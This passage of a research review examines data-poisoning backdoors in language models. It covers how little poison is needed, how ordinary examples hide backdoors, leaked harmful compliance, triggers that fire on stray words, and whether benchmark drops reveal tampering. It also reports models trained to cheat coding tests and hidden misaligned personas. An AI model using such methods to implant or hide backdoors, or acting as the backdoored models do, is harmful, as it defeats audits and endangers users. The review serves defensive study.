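Cutting the poisoning rate tenfold cuts the loss of accuracy on clean inputs about a hundredfold. If 10% poison lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point, 1% would lower it by about a hundredth of a point. The loss is so small because the poison moves the decision boundary slightly, which lowers accuracy on one class and raises it by almost the same amount on the other.

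Seddik and Seddik also compare a neuron with fixed features to one that adapts its features to the data. When the amount of poison is cut to a hundredth, the fixed neuron needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the adaptive one needs a trigger only about three times as strong. In both cases, clean accuracy falls by no more than order p². A language model also learns its own features, so this may help to explain why so little poison can work. But one neuron with unlimited data is very different from a language model, so the result supports the general pattern more strongly than it supports any particular figure.

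### What ordinary examples do

A poisoned training set nearly always contains ordinary examples too. The model can learn from them when not to produce the implanted behavior, which can make the backdoor both stronger and harder to notice.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, explain the effect with a regression model. In a simplified version, the strength of the implanted behavior is

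score = a × task + b × trigger

where "task" and "trigger" are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every poisoned example contains both, so it fixes only the sum a + b. The model could tie the behavior to the task, to the trigger or partly to each. Ordinary examples of the same task contain no trigger and don't show the behavior, so they push a toward zero. The trigger then has to account for the behavior alone.

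Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer with obsolete 19th-century bird names when the user had a particular name. After training on these examples alone, the model wrote as though it lived in the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions from users with that name. The researchers then kept the same poisoned examples and added ordinary ones, in which users with other names received current bird names. The rate rose to 71.9% for the chosen name and stayed low for other names.

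The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where clean examples raised the backdoor's success on new digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. The backdoor almost never affected digits without the trigger. Clean examples can therefore improve both normal performance and the attack's success.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test detectors, and they deliberately included ordinary examples in the training data. Some repeat the poisoned requests without the trigger and with normal answers, to keep untriggered behavior fixed. Others are general instructions, to preserve ability. Averaged over four benchmarks, the backdoored models scored within roughly 2.5% of matched clean controls, though the difference was larger on one of the four, TruthfulQA.

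Ordinary examples can keep a model's ordinary answers normal without removing a harmful behavior, even when nobody intends to create a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Training on insecure code alone makes the model give harmful or hostile answers to many unrelated questions. With as little as 10% ordinary conversation in the mixture, it gave such answers less than 0.4% of the time on a standard set of questions. But when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave such answers 22.3% of the time.

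### Reusing what the model already knows

An implanted behavior may also have little effect on normal performance because the model doesn't have to learn much. A model that already writes French, for example, only has to learn to recognize the trigger and switch languages.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of reuse in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During pretraining, the models' developers had planted harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. The researchers copied the activity of one head at a time from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language text became. They used a similar test, without triggers, to find the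 heads that normally carry the output language.

They then compared the ten most important heads for each purpose. The two lists shared three to six heads, which gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all distinct heads in the two lists) of 0.18 to 0.43. The index expected by chance is below 0.01.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) finds that the reuse is only partial. In the 8-billion-parameter model, early layers assemble the trigger into a signal. Through much of the middle of the network, classifiers trained to recognize French in the model's internal activity don't detect it. The last layer then turns the signal into French words, using a component that also processes ordinary French. So the model seems to have learned a new internal route to output it could already produce.

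This path responds to more than the exact trigger. When the trigger's three words were reordered, four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs would not reveal how often these other orders work.

Neither paper compares ordinary performance with and without the backdoor, so the link between reuse and a small performance loss is an inference. Reuse could also make the loss larger if changing a shared component disrupted its normal function. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

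Pruning experiments by Hughes and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the behavior. When they removed half of the attention heads or feed-forward layers, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 58% to 44%. Guessing gives 25%, so the models lost roughly 40% of their score above chance. The success rate of backdoors that slant a model's tone fell by a similar share, from 46% to about 26%. The success rate of backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests fell by a larger share, from about 21% to between 7% and 10%. Refusal backdoors may depend on fewer components, while tone backdoors seem to be spread about as widely as general knowledge.

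### When a cost should appear

The loss argument predicts damage where its conditions fail, starting with overlap between triggered and ordinary inputs. Suppose a given input is k times as common among the poisoned examples as among the ordinary ones, after allowing for the size of each group, and the ordinary examples all give it the same answer. The lowest-loss model then assigns the attacker's answer a probability of

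pk ÷ (pk + 1 − p)

At a poisoning rate of 1%, an input that is equally common among poisoned and clean examples (k = 1) gets the attacker's answer with a probability of 1%, so the model's top answer stays correct. The attacker's answer becomes the top answer only when k exceeds 99. At a poisoning rate of 50%, this happens as soon as k exceeds 1. Overlap should therefore reduce clean accuracy much more when a large share of the data is poisoned. An always-on bias is an extreme case of overlap, because a question about its subject is both an ordinary input and a triggered one.

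Poisoning is also likely to damage normal behavior when the training data lacks contrasting examples. If no ordinary example resembles the poisoned ones, a model that misbehaves on every similar input has the same training loss as one that responds only to the trigger. This would explain why Lamerton and Roger's model showed its loyalty in the wrong circumstances much more often when it was trained without examples of when to withhold it.

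Intense training, with many passes over a narrow dataset or large changes to the weights, can also erase skills that the ordinary examples don't exercise. This may have caused the failures in multi-step tasks that Dai et al. and Huang et al. reported, though fine-tuning on clean data can have the same effect.

Training meant to protect clean behavior can weaken the backdoor or damage general ability. Hughes and colleagues trained some models with an added penalty for differing from the original model's outputs and internal activity on clean inputs. Refusal backdoors then succeeded about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without the penalty. The penalty seems to have conflicted with the internal changes that these backdoors require. In Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoors failed and general ability collapsed too. The model scored about 25% on HellaSwag, no better than guessing, compared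 with 78% for a clean fine-tune. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, since similar settings had worked on smaller models.

Finally, the model may learn a broader rule than the attacker intended. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful in ways unrelated to recipes.

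### Researchers select for attacks that leave no mark

A typical first attempt at a backdoor would probably reduce normal performance more than published results suggest, because many researchers count unchanged accuracy as part of success and tune for it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, defines a well-trained backdoored model as one that gives the attacker's label on poisoned samples while keeping satisfactory accuracy on clean ones. Hughes and colleagues call their backdoors "high-quality" partly because they preserve clean performance.

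Pallakonda and colleagues provide a rare look at results before the best ones are selected. Of the 161 training mixtures they tried, only 38 (24%) produced a working backdoor that leaked on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. They varied the mixtures deliberately, so this isn't an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed at the first attempt. But it does show how much a full set of attempts can differ from the best few.

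A careful attacker can select in the same way. If attempts are independent and each has a one-in-four chance of producing a working backdoor with little leakage, ten attempts give a 94% chance of at least one such backdoor.

However, some of the apparent benefit of selection may be luck. Suppose a researcher trains ten equally good versions, measures each with a standard error of one point, and reports the highest clean score. That score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which could hide a real loss of the same size. An attacker who chooses a model this way gains nothing from the lucky score if the buyer runs a fresh test, which will tend to show the true performance.

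Selection also requires control over the finished model. A dishonest developer can train many versions, test them and release the best. An outsider who plants documents on the web usually gets one attempt, in a training run someone else controls. The outsider can test the attack on smaller models first, but can't discard the victim's model if it turns out badly. For these attacks, the attempts that failed or leaked into other behavior are a better guide than the published successes, but they rarely reach publication.

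## Where did side effects show up?

Some published models show side effects of tampering on ordinary inputs, and a few studies have measured them closely. These side effects fall into three groups. With lost ability, a model does worse at tasks it could do before, such as answering science questions. With shifted conduct, it can still do those tasks but behaves differently on ordinary inputs, for example by refusing fewer harmful requests. With an imprecise trigger, the model has learned the trigger too broadly, so inputs that only resemble it also produce the implanted behavior.

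### Eight hundred backdoored models and their controls

The broadest evidence comes from ToxScreen, the collection of about 800 backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues built to test methods of finding triggers. They fine-tuned six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. Each backdoor had one of four aims:

- Refusal backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests.
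- Misclassification backdoors make a model that is working as a safety filter label harmful requests as safe.
- Sentiment backdoors make its answers extremely negative in tone.
- Entity backdoors make it speak negatively about one public figure.

The triggers included single words, groups of related names and a writing style. Entity backdoors need no added words, because they activate whenever the public figure comes up. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, most often 10%.

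For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the ordinary examples alone, then compared accuracy on four benchmarks. ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions.

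For every attack, the average over the four benchmarks and the individual scores on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande all stayed within roughly 2.5% of the control's. This is good evidence against a general loss of ability, because it covers many models and uses the right baseline.

However, an average of four benchmarks can hide a large change in one of them. If one score moves by 10 points and the other three stay the same, the average moves by only 2.5. Something close to this happened with TruthfulQA, where some models' scores differed from their control's by up to about 10 points.

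### Truthfulness scores moved in both directions

On average, refusal backdoors lowered TruthfulQA accuracy, while sentiment and entity backdoors raised it. The test has 817 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 2.5 points. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain a change of 10 points, even though the largest of many changes is partly luck. Variation between training runs could explain more of it, but Hughes and colleagues don't estimate how much clean runs differ from one another.

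The direction of the change also varies more than these averages suggest. In a forum post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report changes from about −7.5 to +10 points, and say they saw this variation in both refusal and sentiment backdoors. The two accounts are compatible if the averages differ by type of backdoor while individual models of each type vary widely. In that case, a rise or fall in one model's score would be weak evidence of which behavior someone had implanted.

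These changes probably reflect how the models behave more than what they know. A model scores well on TruthfulQA by rejecting attractive false claims. Training a model to write gloomy answers might make it reject more claims of every kind, and training it to go along with harmful requests might make it accept more. Hughes and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why TruthfulQA scores rise in some cases and fall in others while science and language scores barely change. The usefulness of such a change as a warning sign of tampering depends on how often harmless fine-tuning causes one too.

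### Harmful behavior without the trigger

The table below shows the percentage of test inputs on which the implanted behavior appeared, first without the trigger and then with it. Each entry is for the strongest backdoor that Hughes and colleagues produced for that model and behavior.

| Model | Refusal | Misclassification | Sentiment | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 → 38 | 13 → 100 | 2 → 83 | 0 → 95 |
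| Qwen3-4B | 13 → 22 | 1 → 100 | 1 → 85 | 0 → 63 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1 → 64 | 14 → 100 | 2 → 5 | 3 → 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 → 82 | 1 → 15 | 1 → 71 | 0 → 97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45 → 79 | 0 → 70 | 3 → 75 | 0 → 55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 → 40 | 8 → 96 | 1 → 8 | 0 → 100 |

The refusal backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B leaked most. Without the trigger, the Llama model complied with 23% of harmful requests and the Gemma model with 45%, even though their training data included refusals of such requests when the trigger was absent.

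Hughes and colleagues say that untriggered behavior generally stayed close to that of the clean controls, with these two models as the exceptions. They plot the controls' rates but don't give the numbers, so we can't calculate how much of the 23% or 45% came from the poison. We need those numbers because some models comply with many harmful requests before anyone tampers with them. In *BackdoorLLM*, the original Mistral-7B-Instruct did so 84% of the time.

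A strong backdoor doesn't have to make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is absent. The OLMo model complied with 64% of harmful requests with the trigger and only 1% without it. Model size doesn't explain why some models complied more often without the trigger either, since the two that did so most are neither the smallest nor the largest.

The zero scores for entity backdoors are weak evidence against side effects, because the judge counted only negative remarks about the chosen public figure and the untriggered prompts didn't mention him. A model that had become harsher about everyone else would still have scored zero.

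Some backdoors hardly worked, including the misclassification backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B and the sentiment backdoors in OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. The benchmark averages probably include such failures. A model that never learned the implanted behavior may keep its scores, but those scores are weak evidence of how a working backdoor affects performance.

### Other words that worked as triggers

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether other tokens could activate the backdoors. For each of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, they put about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, where the trigger had been in training, and counted how often the implanted behavior appeared on about 150 prompts. The planted trigger had the highest success rate in 14 combinations and ranked among the top three in 17.

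In Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, the planted trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but half of the random tokens also made it comply with at least 53%. The model complied with 23% of requests with no added token, although that test may have used different prompts. In Qwen3-4B with a refusal backdoor, 344 other tokens worked better than the planted trigger.

Clean accuracy can reveal little about this problem, as a misclassification backdoor in Qwen3-4B shows. According to the table, the model labeled only 1% of harmful requests safe without the trigger and 100% with it, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped its label. If these figures describe the same trained version, its clean accuracy was almost perfect even though nearly any stray token could set off the backdoor.

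The training data probably explains this. For single-word triggers, it included no requests with a wrong word in the trigger's place, so nothing taught the model to ignore other odd words.

People have found many strings, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals of ordinary models too. In their forum post, Hughes and colleagues describe the backdoored models as significantly more susceptible to jailbreaks, which suggests that the poisoned training worsened a weakness the models already had.

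A trigger can also spread to related ideas. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on various phrases that refer to Joe Biden, then tested them with his plain name, which the training data never used. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the refusal backdoor, at rates of up to 97%. The trigger the model learned was apparently closer to "prominent American politician" than to Biden specifically. People often mention such names, so someone could set off this backdoor without knowing it exists, although only the answers to harmful requests would change.

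Training that tried to suppress the traces of tampering, as described earlier, weakened the refusal backdoors and damaged the 8B model's general ability.

### Preserved scores in an "undeployable" model

The ToxScreen paper says its backdoors "preserve clean-task performance", while the forum post says that naive backdoor techniques "often fry the models in ways that would make them undeployable". Both can be true of the same models, because the paper's claim is about benchmark accuracy, while the post's claim also covers how the models behave.

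In the post, Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model keeps both its capabilities and reasonable behavior. A model that failed an ordinary audit would never be deployed, so nobody would need to search it for a trigger. A model that complies with 45% of harmful requests could fail this standard even if its benchmark scores were normal.

"Undeployable" is a judgment, and the post gives no threshold for it. A company that runs a public chatbot would probably reject such a model, but someone who uses it to summarize reports on a private computer might never notice the problem. The post also says that most models showed no leakage of the refusal backdoor without the trigger, so "often" must be based mainly on the truthfulness scores and the response to random tokens.

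Hughes and colleagues also call their own attacks unrealistic, because they rely on fine-tuning that takes little compute and that a developer would be unlikely to put into production unchanged. A more careful attacker might cause fewer side effects. The models are better evidence of what happens when someone follows a standard method with little further tuning.

### A poisoned model that lost ability

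The clearest drop in general benchmark scores comes from *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether averaging a backdoored model's weights with those of other models would remove the backdoor. One experiment used backdoored language models from a 2023 competition in detecting hidden triggers. These models write a fixed piece of text when the input contains a trigger phrase.

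The table compares a backdoored model with a benign one and includes the model made by merging them. Scores and changes are in percentage points. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, PIQA tests knowledge of how everyday objects work, and ARC-Easy is the easier part of ARC.

| Benchmark | Benign model | Backdoored model | Change | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
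| WinoGrande | 56.4 | 54.9 | −1.5 | 55.7 |
| PIQA | 72.5 | 67.4 | −5.1 | 70.4 |
| LAMBADA | 61.8 | 50.0 | −11.8 | 55.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 57.0 | 45.3 | −11.7 | 53.0 |

Arora and colleagues call the drop significant but report no statistical test. The drops on LAMBADA and ARC-Easy are too large to come from the choice of questions, since LAMBADA has more than 5,000 items and ARC-Easy more than 2,000. The small drop on WinoGrande could be chance. It is also weak evidence about damage, because guessing scores 50% on that test and the benign model scored only 6.4 points higher.

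By contrast, in the Pythia-6.9B experiment by Souly and colleagues, the backdoored model's scores on the same four benchmarks differed from the clean model's by at most 0.3 points.

Different baselines may explain part of the contrast. Souly and colleagues compared two models that had shared nearly all of their training. Arora and colleagues don't give the name or size of the model they tested, or say how the benign model they compared it with was trained. If the two models differed in their ordinary training as well as in the poison, the gap reflects both differences. The contrast may also arise because the competition's organizers, who wanted people to search for triggers, had less reason than an attacker to protect ordinary performance.

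Merging lowered the attack success rate from 98.5% to 2.0% under the simplest method of generating text. It also reversed just over half of the average drop in benchmark scores. The merged model scored higher than the poisoned one on all four tests, whereas many other defenses lower ordinary scores.

The damage was much smaller in a second experiment in the same paper. Arora and colleagues tested a model poisoned with AutoPoison to mention a particular restaurant chain in its answers. Its text scored 67.0 for coherence, compared with 67.8 for a benign model, and its perplexity was 4.1, compared with 3.6. But the backdoor was also weak, as the model mentioned the chain in only 3.4% of its answers. A stronger backdoor might have reduced quality more.

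### Bad advice that escaped its trigger

A model's behavior can change much more than its benchmark scores suggest. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. One might expect a trigger to confine this effect, since the model would have learned to misbehave only when the trigger is present.

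Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations containing risky financial advice. They put a trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. They asked general questions unrelated to finance and measured how often the answers were misaligned. They tested each model with its own trigger and under five other conditions: the default prompt, an ordinary instruction to be helpful, and three personas.

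They summarize the result with a narrowness score:

narrowness = rate under the training trigger − average rate under the other prompts

Narrowness would be 100 points for a model that misbehaved in every answer with its trigger and never without it, and zero for one that misbehaved equally often with and without it. The next table shows how often models misbehaved with and without the trigger, in percent, for four types of trigger. The scores come from unrounded rates, so one of them differs slightly from the result of subtracting the rates in the table.

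| Trigger type | With the trigger | Under other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7 | 49.3 | 11.4 |
| Date | 60.8 | 40.3 | 20.5 |
| Rare persona | 67.0 | 27.7 | 39.3 |
| Number | 57.1 | 48.8 | 8.2 |

With the trigger, the models gave misaligned answers about 61% of the time, and under the other prompts they still did so about 42% of the time, for an average narrowness of only 19.9 points. Anyone who chatted with such a model would soon notice the misalignment. Zhao and colleagues report no benchmark scores for these models, so we don't know whether a capability test would have detected anything.

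Unusually for backdoored models, these were trained only on examples that contained the trigger, so the data had no examples of how to behave without it. The regression model of Clarke and colleagues predicts problems in this situation. The result is therefore a better guide to fine-tuning under a fixed prompt than to an attack that mixes poisoned and ordinary examples.

Other experiments in the paper support this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to cheat on coding tasks by writing programs that pass only the visible tests. When they trained it only under a generic helpful-assistant prompt, it cheated on 69.0% of tasks under that prompt and 69.5% under others. When they also trained it on the original model's own answers under the default prompt, cheating rose to 85.1% under the training prompt but fell to 9.2% under the others.

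The same idea worked for the models that gave bad advice. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior under the default prompt. Average misconduct under the other prompts fell from 42% to 3%, while misconduct with the trigger stayed at about the same level. A backdoor can therefore work without widespread leakage.

Side effects also depend on the trigger. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior in many contexts. They say that training in a context internally close to this default changes behavior everywhere, while training in a more distant context has a narrower effect. Across 120 models that learned four behaviors, distance from the default correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The rare persona had the narrowest effect of the four triggers, which fits this account,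 but four triggers are too few to test it.

### Misconduct that stayed mostly behind a cue

A backdoored model that Betley and colleagues described in 2025 misbehaved much less without its trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with a distinctive formatting instruction, and on 3,000 ordinary examples. Dubiński and colleagues retrained versions of this model and report that it normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. With the formatting instruction, it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers about its name, and 11% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned.

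About 97% of this training data was ordinary, while Zhao and colleagues trained their models on no ordinary examples. This probably explains much of the difference in leakage. But the studies also used different models, training data and implanted behaviors, so the comparison alone can't establish the cause.

Versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code show the same pattern. Dubiński and colleagues report that the version fine-tuned on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt evoked coding. The version described earlier, trained mostly on ordinary conversation, almost never gave misaligned answers to standard questions but did so about 22% of the time when the prompt included a coding cue.

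These figures also show a weakness of the narrowness score. If the score is simply the rate with the coding cue minus the rate without it, the first model scores 45 points and the second about 22, even though the second misbehaved far less on ordinary questions. A low score can mean that a behavior appears regardless of its trigger or that it is fairly weak even with the trigger, so readers need both rates.

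Nobody had designed the coding cue as a trigger, and other cues were even harder to predict. Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, which is meant to limit unwanted learning by adding an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the odd behavior. For the Hitler data, they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when playing a role. This largely suppressed the persona in nine of ten models, even when prompts used the original formatting. But adding the same instruction at test time brought the persona back in nearly every answer.

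An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also often brought the Hitler persona back, despite its opposite meaning. So did an instruction to be funny when playing a role. With the second instruction, models from some training runs never claimed to be Hitler, while models from others did so up to 90% of the time. A tester who examined only one of these models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

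Later training on good examples nearly eliminated the problem. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had learned from insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful conversations. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a coding cue, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%. Their TruthfulQA accuracy was not meaningfully lower than the original model's, whereas Betley and colleagues' openly misaligned models had scored only 47.4%, well below the original. The score seems to have reflected the models' behavior on ordinary questions but not the misalignment that the cue still triggered.

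### How well can tests separate conduct from ability?

Most studies of emergent misalignment use another model to grade answers. A common rule, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets out, counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 out of 100 for coherence. The coherence requirement keeps a model with damaged language skills from being judged misaligned because it produces gibberish.

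This separation is imperfect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that common tests can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. A model might recommend a dangerous dose because it is hostile or because it has forgotten some pharmacology, and the rule treats both cases the same way if the answer reads well. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, in eight open models and with 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

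Small features of the training data can also change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A difference of a few points between two studies of misconduct may therefore have little to do with their triggers.

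### Which side effects are common?

The table sorts the clearest findings so far by kind. A study can appear in both columns if its models or tests gave different results.

| Side effect | Clear cases | Tests that found little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Arora and colleagues' competition model; Dai and colleagues' Llama model on WebShop; some of Huang and colleagues' agents | Souly and colleagues' Pythia model; Hu and colleagues; *SilentCall*; ToxScreen, apart from TruthfulQA |
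| Shifted conduct | ToxScreen's 8B and 12B refusal models; Zhao and colleagues; insults and harmful compliance in *BackdoorLLM* | Most other ToxScreen models; Hu and colleagues; Betley and colleagues' persona model |
| Imprecise trigger | Random words and politicians' names in ToxScreen; reordered words in the Gaperon models; coding and role-play cues in Dubiński and colleagues | Souly and colleagues; Hu and colleagues; Lamerton and Roger's main models |

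Large losses of ability are uncommon on standard benchmarks, especially when researchers use a matched control. There was no such control for Arora and colleagues' model or for the drop on WebShop, so ordinary training may have caused part of the damage. Huang and colleagues did include a control, yet some of the agents they tested could hardly finish a task. Such failures may be more common in multi-step work than the table suggests, because few studies test it.

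Changes in conduct are more common, but they vary a great deal between models and behaviors. They appear most often in refusals, perhaps partly because researchers test refusals more than other conduct and partly because fine-tuning can disturb refusals even without poison. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety. Attacks that include enough ordinary examples can limit most of the new conduct to prompts with a trigger, but in two of ToxScreen's models some of the new conduct still appeared without it.

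Imprecise triggers may be the most common side effect, at least in models that have learned a working backdoor. Several of the studies that tested words or contexts similar to the trigger found that some of them also activated the backdoor. The evidence is uneven, because researchers may be more likely to run such tests when they suspect a problem, and many attack papers don't run them. Triggers can also be precise, as they were in Hu and colleagues' models and Lamerton and Roger's main models.

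Some cases could belong to more than one group. In *SilentCall*, many of the models that learned the backdoor also made the unauthorized call on some untriggered requests. They may have learned to make the call regardless of the date, which would be shifted conduct, or they may have failed to distinguish between dates. Testing the same requests with a range of dates, and with no date, would help tell these explanations apart.

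## Can a fall in capability scores reveal tampering?

A developer who updates a model usually reruns the standard benchmarks to look for capability regressions, which are falls in score from one version to the next. This check would also test for tampering if poisoning regularly damaged models. But clean updates lower scores too, so a fall is evidence of poisoning only if poisoned updates cause it more often than clean ones do.

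### One model, two baselines

Souly and colleagues tested the general ability of one of their backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models, chosen at random from those fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were poisoned. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't.

They then compared it with the original model and with a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. The first three rows of the table show the share of questions each model answered correctly. The last row shows how often each model refused harmless XSTest requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.

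| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, needless refusals | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 20 points lower than the original on ARC-Easy, 30 lower on ARC-Challenge and 7 lower on PIQA. But it scored 25, 13 and 11 points higher on the same tests than the model fine-tuned without poison. An auditor who could compare it only with the original could easily blame the poison for a loss that ordinary fine-tuning also causes.

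Some of the loss probably comes more from how the models answered than from what they knew. The models had to write out an answer, and the researchers extracted the chosen letter from it. The fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, and Souly and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the models explaining an answer, or discussing the wrong ones, instead of giving a letter. They suggest that the poisoned model kept more ability because its training data was more varied. They also suspect that better-chosen harmless examples would have prevented the loss.

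The two sets of training data may have differed in more than the poison. Souly and colleagues state that their mixtures contain as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. The poisoned model would therefore have trained on 100 harmful answers, 100 refusals and 800 harmless examples. A mixture built by the same rule without poison would contain only harmless examples, so the comparison model would have lacked the refusals too and wouldn't have been a fully matched clean control. But training only on harmless examples wouldn't easily explain why that model's needless refusals rose from 6% to 29%, and the paper doesn't give the exact mixture.

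Each test had only 100 questions, so the standard error of the gap between the two fine-tuned models is about 7 points. The 25-point gap on ARC-Easy is too large to come from the choice of questions, but the other three gaps are less than two standard errors. In their main text, Souly and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly, which fits those three results but not ARC-Easy. The experiment also had only one model of each kind, and a second pair might come out in the opposite order. It is therefore weak evidence that poison helps, but it clearly shows that a large fall from the original score can occur without poison.

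The Pythia comparison by the same team avoided this problem, because its two models had shared nearly all of their training.

### How large must a fall be?

A smaller fall may be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would give a slightly different score even if the model stayed the same. If two models both have an accuracy of about a on n questions, and we treat their scores as independent, then

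standard error of the difference = √(2a(1 − a)/n)

The scores of two equally good models will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the table uses 1.96 standard errors as the threshold for a fall that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error of the difference | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 75% | 0.52 points | 1.0 point |
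| TruthfulQA | 817 | 50% | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |
| A 100-question sample | 100 | 75% | 6.1 points | 12 points |

A real loss can still fall short of the threshold. If an update lowers a model's true MMLU score by one point, the measured fall will exceed one point only about half the time. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, even with the more sensitive method described below.

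Some benchmarks are also less precise than their size suggests. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error tripled.

### Comparing answers one by one

The independent formula wastes information when both models answer the same questions. Most questions are easy for both versions or hard for both, and those can't show which version is better. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If d is the share of such questions, and the two versions are equally good overall, then

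standard error of the paired difference = √(d/n)

If two versions of a model disagree in this way on 5% of MMLU's questions, the standard error falls from 0.52 to 0.19 points and the threshold from about 1.0 to 0.4.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test of whether a faster or cheaper way of running a model has made it less accurate. The test adapts a method published by the statistician McNemar in 1947. In the MMLU example, the two versions would disagree on 702 questions. If the new version were as good as the old one, each should be right on about 351 of them. A one-point fall in the score would mean that the old version was right on 421 and the new one on 281. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split between equally good versions, yet the same one-point fall barely reaches the threshold when the scores are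 treated as independent.

Kübler and colleagues tried the method on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They first reran an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including on different software and hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, because tiny rounding differences can change the text a model generates. The test correctly found no loss in any of these runs. When they stored some of the model's intermediate results less precisely, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. Under the formula that treats the two runs as independent, the same fall is only 1.8 standard errors, too small to meet the threshold.

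They also report detecting a fall of just 0.3 points in a 70B model, but the evidence for it is weaker. The p-value was 0.025 on the most sensitive of their three tests, and they examined 17 variants, so one or two p-values this low could occur by chance.

In another variant of the 8B model, 8.7% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy stayed the same. Anyone looking for tampering should therefore check which questions changed as well as the overall score. A cluster of new errors about one drug would be much more suspicious than the same number scattered over many subjects.

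This is a reason to be careful with their suggestion to save computing time by removing questions whose results almost never change. They ran the unmodified model, with some randomness in its answers, ten times on a 12,032-question test and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these questions loses little when the damage resembles random noise. But a planted false belief could make the model fail a question it had always answered correctly, and the shortened test might omit that question.

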